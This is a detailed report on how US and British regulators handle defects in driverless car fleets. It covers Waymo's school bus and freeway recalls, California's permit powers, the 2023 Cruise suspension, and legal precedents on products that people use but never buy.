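Because Waymo had no duty to report the violations, NHTSA depended on people outside the company to learn of them. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so the school district could document each violation without Waymo's help. This fault was unusually easy to see from outside. If the cars had been passing too close to cyclists instead, no public body would have had the footage.

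Once NHTSA suspects a defect, it can demand almost anything. Its letter of December 3, 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asked Waymo for:

- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus
- complaints, claims, lawsuits and citations from the previous three years, and how Waymo first learned of each incident
- video of each violation, from at least 30 seconds before it to 30 seconds after, with a rendering of the path the software had planned
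- every relevant change to the system since March 2020, and any planned for the next 120 days.

Waymo had until January 20, 2026 to answer NHTSA's letter, according to CBT News, and the penalties for not answering are the same as under the Standing General Order. NHTSA can learn much more this way than from owner complaints. But it has to know enough to ask, and by the time it sent the letter, Waymo had already found a cause, written new software and installed it across the fleet.

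### What counts as the remedy

When a carmaker recalls a brake hose, an inspector can check whether a car has the new one. Waymo's remedy was to change its software so that it would no longer prioritize getting out of a bus's way over staying put. An inspector can confirm that a car has the new software, but not that the car will wait for every school bus.

Different faults can produce the same behavior, which makes it hard to judge a fix. On the morning of January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the update, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does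 not regulate carmakers, describes the incident in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The recall report attributes the problem to software intended to avoid impeding the bus. If that is the defect, the January incident may have nothing to do with it, and the remedy could have worked perfectly. NHTSA's information request defines the problem by what the car does, including passing a school bus at any time while its stop arm is out. Under that definition, a mistaken answer from Michigan is part of the same problem, and new software for the car could not have been enough to fix it. The second definition is better for safety because children getting off a bus face the same risk whatever the reason a car fails to wait. It is also harder on the company, which may have to keep finding new causes before it can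 close the recall.

Frequent updates also make it harder to tell whether the fix worked. The recall covers software from the August 20 release up to, but not including, the November 5 release. Waymo's cars will since have received newer versions, and a fault in one of those could be a failure of the old remedy or a new defect. The feature that made cars give way to buses had been in the software for some time before the original fault appeared, which happened only after Waymo changed how the system made predictions. A similar change could bring the problem back even if nobody touched the code for school buses.

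A remedy also doesn't have to be software. In the recall over flooded roads, the report NHTSA published separates defective systems from corrected ones by the date Waymo changed its operations. It would make more sense to define this kind of remedy as a level of performance that the whole service, including its remote staff, has to maintain through later releases.

The regulator and the company would then have to agree on the minimum level. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is fair up to a point, since five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street that morning. But a fleet could be safer than ordinary traffic and still have the defect its maker promised to remove. A more suitable minimum is the fleet's own record before the August release, when, according to Waymo, this behavior had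 not yet appeared.

### How to test the update

NHTSA said that most incidents came after the update, but that doesn't show that the update made no difference. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it, and nearly a year then passed before the recall query. The additional driving in that longer period could have produced more incidents even if each mile was safer.

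The example below uses invented figures, apart from NHTSA's estimate of two million miles a week. It compares the nine weeks before the update was complete with the 30 weeks after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 18 million | 60 million |
| School bus violations | 18 | 24 |
| Violations per million miles | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Stopped school buses encountered | 36,000 | 48,000 |
| Violations per 1,000 stopped buses | 0.5 | 0.5 |

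Of the 42 violations, 24 came after the update, but the rate per mile fell by 60%. If the risk per mile had stayed the same, we would expect about 32 of the 42 to have come after the update. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

The last two rows reverse the conclusion. In this example, the cars met fewer stopped school buses per mile after the update, perhaps because more of the driving took place on freeways, at night or in school holidays. They were exactly as likely as before to pass each one illegally. NHTSA was therefore right to ask Waymo for the number of encounters. The Standing General Order collects neither that number nor total mileage, so outsiders can't do the calculation with real figures.

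A fix for a fault this common doesn't take long to test. If violations were still happening at a rate of one per million miles, the fleet would have only about a 5% chance of driving three million miles without one. Waymo's fleet drove that far in a week and a half, so the company could have had a useful first result before it filed the recall, although few school buses would have been running during Thanksgiving week. One further violation, like the one on December 1, would not prove that the update had failed, but it would be a reason to keep counting violations before calling the fixes sufficient.

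A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because Waymo's update included other changes to how the cars behaved around school buses, and further releases may have followed. Comparing the old and new software over the same days avoids some of these problems. Waymo installed the update gradually, so both versions were on the road for up to 12 days, but at the rate in the example the whole fleet would have had only three or four violations in that time. Engineers can get more data by running both versions on recordings of past encounters with buses. Waymo said it had validated the change before deploying it, but did not describe the tests in its recall report. Recordings contain only situations the cars have already met, and engineers can't use them to predict what a remote worker will answer.

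Someone outside the company should also check the count. A school district could compare a sample of its camera footage with Waymo's list of incidents. If the cameras caught ten violations and Waymo's list included only seven, NHTSA would know that the company's figures were too low, including those for cities whose buses have no cameras.

Federal rules may eventually standardize some of this. The Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A planned NHTSA rulemaking, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, would seek comment on repeatable tests of driving behavior and on metrics for tracking safety outcomes, but neither would settle the current query.

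Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, particularly for Austin, where the school district's cameras had caught earlier violations. It is weaker evidence for places where nobody is filming, and the period includes the summer holidays. The reply also suggests that citations continued into early 2026, months after the update that Waymo had called sufficient. If later changes to the software or to remote assistance stopped the citations, the recall report describes only part of the remedy.

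## Stopping a service by permit: California and robotaxis

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo needs the DMV's permission to run driverless cars on public roads, so the DMV did not have to prove a defect or wait for Waymo to report one. Eight days later, Waymo filed a federal recall over the behavior that prompted the ban.

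### The November incidents and the order

On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, and a video of the encounter spread widely.

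Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The dates are slightly uncertain because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places the Burlingame incident in the previous week, which fits November 9 better than November 5. Either way, Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes two days before the DMV acted. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

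The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. It noted that restrictions and corrective measures after the May 18 incidents had not prevented this. The order restricted Waymo's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo could still carry passengers on surface streets, and it could test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

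The public learned of the order on November 17, six days after it took effect. Waymo then said it had also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Two of the five, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, are in California. The DMV has no authority in the other three, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

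### Two recalls, one without a repair

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The other covers intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

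Each of the two November recalls covers 4,488 vehicles. Rivers gives this number for both, and 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on NHTSA's recall data, gives it for the hand-signal recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the number at 3,871, but NHTSA (2026) gives that figure for the June construction zone recall. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recalls also cover the sixth.

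Waymo had finished the software update for hand signals on November 6, so it again filed a recall after completing the repair. It had no repair for closed lanes. In the meantime it kept the cars away from the danger, as in its recall over flooded roads, this time by keeping them off freeways.

Until Waymo finishes the new software, keeping the cars away is the only protection for road workers. In California, Waymo needs the DMV's agreement to bring them back. In Phoenix, Miami and Austin, Waymo itself chose to leave the freeways. If it returned there before fixing the fault, NHTSA could argue that Waymo had abandoned the measure it reported, but the agency would have to use the slow federal procedure to enforce that view.

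The recalls also don't cover all of California's concerns. Waymo describes one as concerning closed lanes and the other as concerning intersections. A traffic break on a moving freeway fits neither description, although Rivers connects it with the closed-lane recall. The DMV has required Waymo to show that its cars can respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. A regulator that controls permission to drive can set conditions on the whole service, whereas a recall remedy has to match the defect that the company or NHTSA has identified.

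| | California's freeway restriction | The closed-lane recall |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | A hazard in how the cars operate | A safety defect in the driving system |
| Who starts it | The DMV | Waymo, unless NHTSA makes its own finding |
| Immediate effect | Driverless cars must stay off freeways | Waymo must report the defect and provide a remedy |
| Where it applies | California | The whole United States |
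| Who decides when driving resumes | The DMV | Waymo |

### What a California permit covers

California's current rules took effect in stages from April 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines deployment as "the operation of an autonomous vehicle on public roads outside of a testing program" that the department has authorized. The definition does not depend on a sale, a customer or who owns the vehicle, so a company that used driverless cars only to move its own staff would still need a permit.

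Companies move from testing with a safety driver to driverless testing and then to deployment. To apply for a deployment permit for ordinary cars, a company must normally have driven at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads in the conditions it wants to operate in. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicles, software and operations are safe. The DMV may have outside experts review it.

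Each permit is tied to an operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions for which a company has designed its system. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) records that the DMV last approved the company's domain on November 21, 2025. The maker must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain. To expand the domain, a company must submit an updated safety case and usually drive another 25,000 test miles. The November order therefore removed one kind of road from an existing permission, and the rest of the service continued.

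The maker also certifies that its system can detect and respond to situations on the road in compliance with California traffic law. The DMV's condition for lifting the restriction is similar, but after several failures, Waymo now has to produce evidence of how its cars perform in these situations.

To get a permit to deploy its cars, a maker must also show that it can pay judgments for injury, death or property damage, up to the $5 million set by state law. It can do so through insurance, a bond or its own resources. An injured person still has to establish liability, but is more likely to be paid after winning.

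Waymo needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides, in addition to the DMV permit that governs driving. The commission grants this permission under a 2020 decision that builds on the DMV's permits, according to CPUC (2026). This gives the state a second way to stop a paid service.

If Waymo sold its cars, the buyers would depend on its permit too. The rules require makers to tell buyers and lessees that they may use the automated system only while the maker holds a valid permit. Under another rule, the maker must not let a car that somebody else owns or leases drive itself until the car has the latest validated safety updates. That rule does not cover the maker's own fleet, for which the maker promises to make safety updates as necessary.

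### How the DMV learns of a danger and acts on it

California has partly filled the gap that federal reporting rules leave for traffic violations without a crash. Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to send the maker of a driverless car a notice of noncompliance when they see the car break a traffic law, and the maker must respond within 72 hours. The DMV can also demand information about violations or risky behavior, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Makers must report hard braking, system failures and miles driven, so the DMV can calculate how often some incidents happen per mile. But a violation that no officer sees may still go unreported unless it falls into a reporting category or the DMV asks about it.

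Local emergency officials can act faster by sending a company an electronic notice that closes an area, for example around a fire. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit if its cars violate the closure.

For wider dangers, the DMV may limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A regulator that can only suspend a whole service may hesitate to act when the danger is confined to freeways. Waymo said it was providing more than half a million trips a week across its markets. Most of its service could continue under the November order.

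The DMV has not published a deadline for its review, or a number of test miles or successful encounters that would be enough for it to lift the restriction. This lets the DMV use its judgment about a fault that engineers do not yet fully understand, but it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. The DMV could reduce this problem by publishing the evidence it relies on when it lifts the restriction.

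A company can contest the loss of a permit. The 2026 rules refer to hearing requirements for suspension and revocation, and California courts can review agency decisions. Those provisions are less clear about how much of this protection applies to a partial restriction. So far, Waymo has said it is working with the DMV to resume freeway driving, which may be quicker than litigation. If Waymo sued, the court would also have to consider road workers' safety while the case continued.

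### Cruise in 2023

The last time California stopped a major robotaxi service, the company's candor mattered as much as its software. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

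Cruise met with the DMV the next day. The department later said that the video Cruise showed ended with the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had planned to rely on the video to inform regulators, that internet problems had interrupted it in some meetings, and that the employees had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them.

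At the time, the DMV normally had to give 30 days' written notice before suspending a deployment permit, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. It could act immediately when safety required it, and on October 24 it suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide.

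In November, Cruise issued a federal recall of the collision software in 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. The driverless service had already stopped by then. As in Waymo's case three years later, a state order came first, followed by a nationwide pause by the company and then a recall.

The penalties took longer. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete reporting. It also admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. These payments totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion.

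Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fine. It had not restarted driverless service in California when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. General Motors cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension cannot fully explain the decision. Still, a company that needs a regulator's continuing permission to operate risks more than a fine when it gives an incomplete answer.

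In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the California DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Under a newer power to impose partial limits, the DMV can now order such a cut if a company refuses.

### States that rely less on permits

Waymo's other freeway markets are in states that regulate driverless cars differently from California. Florida allows them without a special state permit if they meet conditions such as having insurance, and it bars cities from adding their own rules. Arizona requires companies to certify that their cars can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails, but it does not review a detailed safety case before service begins.

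A state with light rules can still intervene after a serious accident. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The death made international news, and Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash. California's system, by contrast, gave officials a reason to examine repeated violations in which nobody had been hurt, and a regular procedure for acting on them.

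Texas has moved closer to California's approach. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorization before running driverless vehicles commercially, and allows the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to suspend or restrict that authorization. The application relies mainly on the company's own statements that it meets the requirements, so entering the market is easier than in California, but the state can still remove a dangerous service. That power matters more than the entry requirements for the November problem, since Waymo had passed California's entry tests long before its cars drove into the closed lanes.

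### Britain's license for the operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates both the driving system and the service nationally. Before authorizing a vehicle as self-driving, the government must be satisfied that it can drive safely and legally. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, then remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys. One company can hold both roles, as Waymo would if it developed and ran its own fleet.

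This separation is useful when a fault lies partly outside the car. A US recall can address a remote worker's mistake, like the one in Waymo's January school bus incident, only if the mistake is treated as a defect in a vehicle or its equipment. The British regulator could examine the operator's staffing and procedures directly, and could change, suspend or withdraw either company's permission. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. This rule addresses conduct like Cruise's in its meetings with regulators.

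Under a separate permit scheme for automated passenger services, a service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. Most of the Act depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. So there is little evidence yet of how quickly British regulators would use these powers.

### Whether Washington should take over

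In the US, the federal government has traditionally regulated how companies build vehicles, while the states have licensed drivers and set traffic rules. A driverless car does not fit this division, because the software that drives it is part of the vehicle. When the DMV asks whether Waymo's software can recognize a construction zone, it is assessing both a driver's competence and a product's performance.

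The existing federal statute prevents a state from enforcing its own vehicle safety standard where a different federal standard covers the same aspect of performance. NHTSA has no standard for how a car should drive through a construction zone, so California has considerable freedom to set its own requirements. If the agency's planned rules for automated driving included such a standard, a company could argue that it overrode the state's requirement even without a new act of Congress.

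In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles unless their rules matched federal ones. The Senate did not pass its own version. Representative Bob Latta, who sponsored the 2017 bill, revived it in early 2026 with a federal requirement for safety cases, a much higher cap on the number of vehicles exempt from existing standards, and limits on state regulation. No such law was in force when the DMV acted in November.

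The industry argues that the same software should not need a separate approval in every state. Its case is especially strong for trucks. Driverless trucks began carrying freight commercially in Texas in 2025, but California did not allow companies even to test heavy ones until April 2026. To deploy them there, a company must first complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one. California accepts up to 400,000 miles from other states toward each total, which reduces the duplication, but a truck driving between the two states must still meet both states' rules. Manufacturers also argue that a national rule would let them invest with more confidence and compete with Chinese companies.

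States respond that the federal government has nothing to replace their permits. NHTSA does not approve a driverless service before it starts, and it has no quick way to order one off the road. State and local agencies employ the police officers and many of the road workers these cars encounter, and they often hear about a problem first. If the Burlingame incident happened on November 5, California restricted freeway driving six days later.

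The November case also partly supports the industry. A software fault shared by a whole fleet is as dangerous in Phoenix as in San Francisco, but California could protect road workers only within the state. A federal regulator with the DMV's powers could have stopped freeway driving in all five markets with a single order. If the states lost their powers before NHTSA gained comparable ones, however, the company would be left to decide whether to stop freeway driving.

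Much would depend on how Congress worded the limits on the states. The 2017 bill would have let them keep their rules on licensing and traffic, unless a rule was an "unreasonable restriction" on a vehicle's design, construction or performance. California could have defended its freeway order as a traffic rule. Waymo could have replied that the DMV was regulating performance, since the cars may return to freeways only once the company proves what its software can detect. A court would then have had to decide which description was right, and the cars might or might not have been allowed on freeways in the meantime.

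## Earlier US cases of goods that were used but never sold

Long before robotaxis, US law had to deal with dangerous things that people used but did not buy. Courts and Congress set different rules for amusement rides, rental cars and laboratory tests. People who sought compensation from a maker that had kept its product faced a further obstacle, because strict liability developed around products that a business had released to others.

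### Amusement rides

The Zipper is a fairground ride with 12 cars on a long rotating boom. Its maker, Chance Manufacturing, sold 93 of them between 1968 and 1977, all to commercial operators. In 1977 the CPSC alleged that car doors had opened in mid-air and that at least four riders had fallen to their deaths. It asked a court to stop every Zipper until Chance and the operators had corrected the fault. Chance replied that the Zipper was not a "consumer product" and that the agency therefore had no authority over it.

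The Consumer Product Safety Act covers articles that a business produces or distributes for sale to consumers. It also covers articles meant "for the personal use, consumption or enjoyment of a consumer" at home, at school, "in recreation, or otherwise". In a 1974 opinion, the CPSC said that people use an amusement ride when they ride it, whether or not they pay. Chance argued that riders never hold or control the machine. It also pointed to the Act's provisions on repairs and refunds, which seem to be written for products that consumers have in their possession.

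In *Consumer Product Safety Com'n v. Chance Mfg. Co* (1977), Judge John Pratt of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with the Consumer Product Safety Commission over the Zipper, a carnival ride. He found that sitting in the ride's cars and being exposed to their dangers was enough to count as personal use. Pratt added that the ruling would not support regulating subways or elevators, because people take those to get somewhere, whereas they ride the Zipper for its own sake.

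Two years later, four gondolas of an aerial ride called the Swiss Skyride collided and fell at the State Fair of Texas, killing a passenger. The fair owned the ride and another company operated it. They let a CPSC engineer look at it from a distance but refused a closer inspection. In *State Fair of Texas v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1981), the Fifth Circuit upheld the agency's right to inspect the ride and its records. The majority's test was "not the customer's legal relation to a product, but the consumer's physical exposure". The companies relied on the riders' lack of control over the ride, but the majority saw this as a reason to regulate, because people who cannot control a machine may be in greater danger from it and have little chance to judge its condition.

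The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reached the opposite result about a similar ride in Tulsa. In *Robert K. Bell Enterprises, Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1981), it decided that Congress had added the words about personal use to cover free samples, loans and leases of the same kinds of goods that consumers buy. It read "use" as implying that the user would ordinarily control the article. The court also objected that a test based on exposure would exclude very little, a concern the dissenting judge in the Texas case shared.

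Chance had sold its Zippers to operators, and the Texas fair had bought its Skyride. A ride operated by its own maker would be further from an ordinary sale. The statute would still apply to that ride on the Fifth Circuit's reading, because the definition covers articles "produced or distributed" for consumers' use. On the Tenth Circuit's reading it probably would not, since the maker would keep both possession and control.

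The maker might even have a clearer duty to report defects than a park that bought its ride. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who makes or imports a consumer product is a manufacturer, but a retailer is a business that receives a product in order to sell or distribute it to consumers. A park that sells tickets does not obviously do that. The CPSC nevertheless faulted parks for failing to report. Its *Commission Files Complaints Following Fatal Accidents On Amusement Park Rides* describes complaints against the owner and the operator of the Texas ride, and against Marriott, which owned and ran a California roller coaster where someone had died.

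Congress ended the dispute on August 13, 1981, six weeks after the Fifth Circuit's ruling. It removed rides "permanently fixed to a site" from the CPSC's authority and expressly kept mobile rides within it. Klayman and Goodman (1982), in *CPSA Amendment*, attribute the change largely to lobbying. A trade association for about 500 parks had opened a Washington office the year before. It told Congress that only about 2,500 of some 170 million riders were injured each year, and that the industry and the states could look after safety. The first draft of the amendment exempted all rides, but some members objected to exempting traveling carnivals. The Supreme Court had agreed to hear the Texas case but vacated the judgment as moot after the amendment.

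The compromise has some logic, because a park stays under one state's inspectors while a carnival moves between states. But parks and carnivals can use the same ride design. After an Enterprise ride killed a rider in Dallas in 1983, the CPSC (1984) announced a corrective plan for mobile Enterprise rides, though according to its notice there were also Enterprise rides at 12 stationary sites. Fixed rides are subject to voluntary industry standards and to state and local rules, according to the law firm Mintz's *Hot CPSC Jurisdictional Issues* (2016).

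The Consumer Product Safety Act excludes motor vehicles, so it does not cover robotaxis. The old dispute matters more for other machines that a company might keep and operate among the public, such as a play robot in a shopping center. The 1981 amendment dealt only with rides, so Congress never decided whether a consumer must control a machine to count as using it. Because the Texas judgment no longer stands, a company would cite the Tenth Circuit's narrower ruling.

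### Rental cars

In 2004 the sisters Raechel and Jacqueline Houck died in a rented car that its maker had recalled over a power-steering hose but nobody had repaired. The car caught fire on the highway, lost its steering and hit a truck head-on. Enterprise, the rental company, later conceded that its negligence was the sole legal cause of the deaths, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Raechel and Jacqueline Houck Safe Rental Car Act of 2013* (2014).

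The law let rental companies, like private owners, leave recalled cars unrepaired, even though the companies' customers were the people at risk. Rental companies told congressional investigators that they took cars with safety defects out of service, but they decided for themselves which defects counted. A Hertz executive said it could be hard to tell which recall was "a true safety recall". NHTSA answered that every safety recall involved an unreasonable risk.

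By 2014 the major rental companies had stopped renting out recalled cars before repairing them, and in 2015 Congress required this of companies with larger fleets. Under the U.S. Code, a rental company must stop renting a recalled car within 24 hours of receiving the maker's notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 cars in its fleet. If the maker has no repair ready, the company may keep renting the car after a temporary alteration, specified in the notice, that removes the risk.

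This looks like the rule that a robotaxi fleet needs, since it stops an owner from exposing customers to a defect it knows about. But it applies only to a "covered rental vehicle". The U.S. Code defines this as a vehicle that

- weighs at most 10,000 pounds when fully loaded
- is "rented without a driver", initially for under four months
- belongs to a fleet of at least 35 vehicles that a rental company uses for rental.

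A robotaxi company could easily meet the limits on weight, time and fleet size, but it is less clear whether its cars are "rented without a driver". That phrase ordinarily separates rental cars, which customers drive, from taxis and limousines, which come with a driver. A passenger's lawyer could argue that a robotaxi fits the words exactly because it has no driver. The argument is weaker on "rented", because a robotaxi passenger buys a journey and does not get the car to use as they please. A court would therefore probably treat the ride as a taxi service and find that the rule does not apply.

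Even if a court accepted the literal argument, the ban might never take effect for a maker-owned fleet. It applies only if the maker has notified the rental company, and the 24 hours start when the company receives the notice. Waymo doesn't send itself this notice. A partner that owned the cars would receive one, but its passengers would still be buying rides.

Congress could close this gap by extending the existing ban to cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver, and by making it take effect when the maker reports the defect to NHTSA. It would also have to adapt the exception for temporary alterations, because keeping cars off freeways changes where they drive and may not alter the cars themselves. With those changes, Waymo could have carried passengers after reporting the defect in June only if it kept the limits it had chosen to impose in May 2026.

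### Laboratory tests

Some laboratories design diagnostic tests and use them only in-house. A doctor sends in a sample, and the laboratory returns a result instead of selling a kit. Examples include genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, but for decades it generally chose not to apply its device rules to these tests.

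By 2024 the FDA thought that policy no longer suited the tests. Large laboratories were using complex sequencing equipment and software and marketing tests nationally, and a wrong result could delay treatment. In May 2024 the agency issued a rule stating that diagnostic products were devices even when a laboratory made them. It planned to phase in reporting and registration first, and review before use later. It estimated that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests at nearly 1,200 laboratories.

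Laboratory groups sued, and on March 31, 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, struck the rule down. Papagiannopoulos explains Jordan's reasoning in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. The statutory definition of a device lists items such as instruments, machines and implants, and ends with "other similar or related article". Jordan read all of these as physical objects. A laboratory test was a service in which trained people used such objects, much as a radiologist uses an X-ray machine. The radiologist's reading of the image is not a device, even though the machine is. Jordan accepted that a test kit packaged for distribution is a device, and distinguished it from tools that laboratory staff bring together temporarily to do their work.

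Other legislation supported this reading. Congress had passed separate laws on laboratories in 1967 and 1988, and Jordan thought the second would have had little purpose if the FDA already controlled the same tests as devices. The FDA's theory also implied that laboratories had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, and that only the agency's decision not to enforce it had protected them.

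The FDA had argued that chemicals, instruments and other parts work together as a physical test system, regardless of who assembles it or how the laboratory charges. It also said that laboratory rules cover how well staff carry out a test, while device rules cover whether the test's design produces medically meaningful results.

The second argument did not persuade the court, but the danger is real. Skilled staff can perform a test perfectly and still give doctors a number unrelated to the disease. The FDA did not appeal, and it formally rescinded the rule in September 2025. Papagiannopoulos writes that, for most of these tests, no federal rule now covers whether the result correctly indicates a medical condition. A company that sells the test as a kit is still subject to FDA regulation, so it has a reason to keep the test and sell only the results.

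The ruling would do little for a robotaxi company, because a car is plainly a physical object and the vehicle safety statute covers any "system, part, or component" of one. It could be more useful to a company that runs a diagnostic AI model on its own computers and sells the model's findings to doctors. Papagiannopoulos expects that parties may cite the decision in disputes over clinical AI. But Jordan's reasoning relied heavily on the role of the trained professionals who develop and perform laboratory tests. The comparison with a radiologist is much weaker if the software produces the finding and nobody with medical training reviews it.

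### Strict liability when the maker keeps the product

Suppose a Waymo car drives into a closed freeway lane, hits a road worker and injures its passenger. Nobody bought the car after Waymo installed its driving system. Under the general US rule, strict liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product, so the first issue is whether Waymo has distributed anything.

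Courts have extended strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, beyond sales. In *Cintrone v. Hertz Truck Leasing* (1965), New Jersey's highest court allowed a strict liability claim by a man who said the brakes of a leased truck had failed. A business that leases out vehicles repeatedly puts them on the road, and the people who use them rely on it to keep them safe. In *Garcia v. Halsett* (1970), a California appeals court went further and allowed strict liability for a customer's injury from a washing machine in a launderette, even though the owner kept the machine on the premises and sold only the use of it.

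Makers have had more success in court when they kept a product for testing. In *Armstrong Rubber v. Urquidez* (1978), a truck driver died after a tire failed during a test. Armstrong had supplied the tire for that purpose and never put it on the market. The Texas Supreme Court said that strict liability did not require a sale, but that the maker must have released the product in some way to the consuming public. Selling other tires like it was not enough. In *Mason v. General Motors* (1986), the highest court in Massachusetts similarly refused to extend warranty claims to a transaction that was neither a sale nor a lease.

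Waymo's passenger can distinguish the tire case fairly easily, because Waymo offers its cars to the public for money and the passenger sits in one much as the launderette customer used the washing machine. Waymo would answer that it sells transportation, which is a service. It could cite *Ferrari v. Grand Canyon Dories* (1995), in which a California appeals court refused to hold a rafting company strictly liable for an allegedly defective raft. It could also cite two New York decisions in which courts denied warranty claims over a Ferris wheel and a ski lift. In one of them, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted in the Zipper case, the court described what a rider buys as "an abstract right to occupy an amusement device".

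The passenger has the better argument, at least where the fault lies in the driving system. The rafting company was using somebody else's product, and whoever had made and sold the raft could still be held strictly liable. Waymo develops the driving system itself. If providing a service protected it from strict liability, nobody would be strictly liable for the software, even though Waymo is best able to correct it and to spread the cost of injuries. A court would also have to accept that the driving system is a product, which is easier for software built into a car than for software that only produces text.

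The road worker has no transaction with Waymo, but that alone does not defeat the claim. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders, who need protection even more than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a different one. But the car in that case had been sold in the ordinary way. The road worker would have to persuade the court that Waymo distributes its cars by carrying other people in them. If it does, it should not matter whether the car was carrying a passenger or driving empty between paid trips. A car on a test run before Waymo had opened the service to anyone would be much closer to Armstrong's tire.

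### Claims that do not depend on a sale

A negligence claim does not require a sale. A motorcyclist who collided with one of Cruise's test cars in San Francisco in December 2017 sued General Motors for negligence, and the case settled. The road worker could argue that Waymo should have kept its cars off freeways after the first construction zone incidents, and could use the dates in Waymo's recall reports to show what it knew. Under an express provision of the U.S. Code, Waymo could not escape liability merely by showing that the car met federal safety standards. The Code also preserves an injured person's other legal remedies when there is a recall.

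The evidence the road worker needed would depend on what the court compared the car with. If it asked whether a careful human driver would have entered the closed lane, the worker might need little more than video of the crash. If it asked whether Waymo's engineers had designed and tested the software carefully, the worker would need internal records and expert witnesses. A claim over a wrong answer from remote staff would be simpler, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' careless work.

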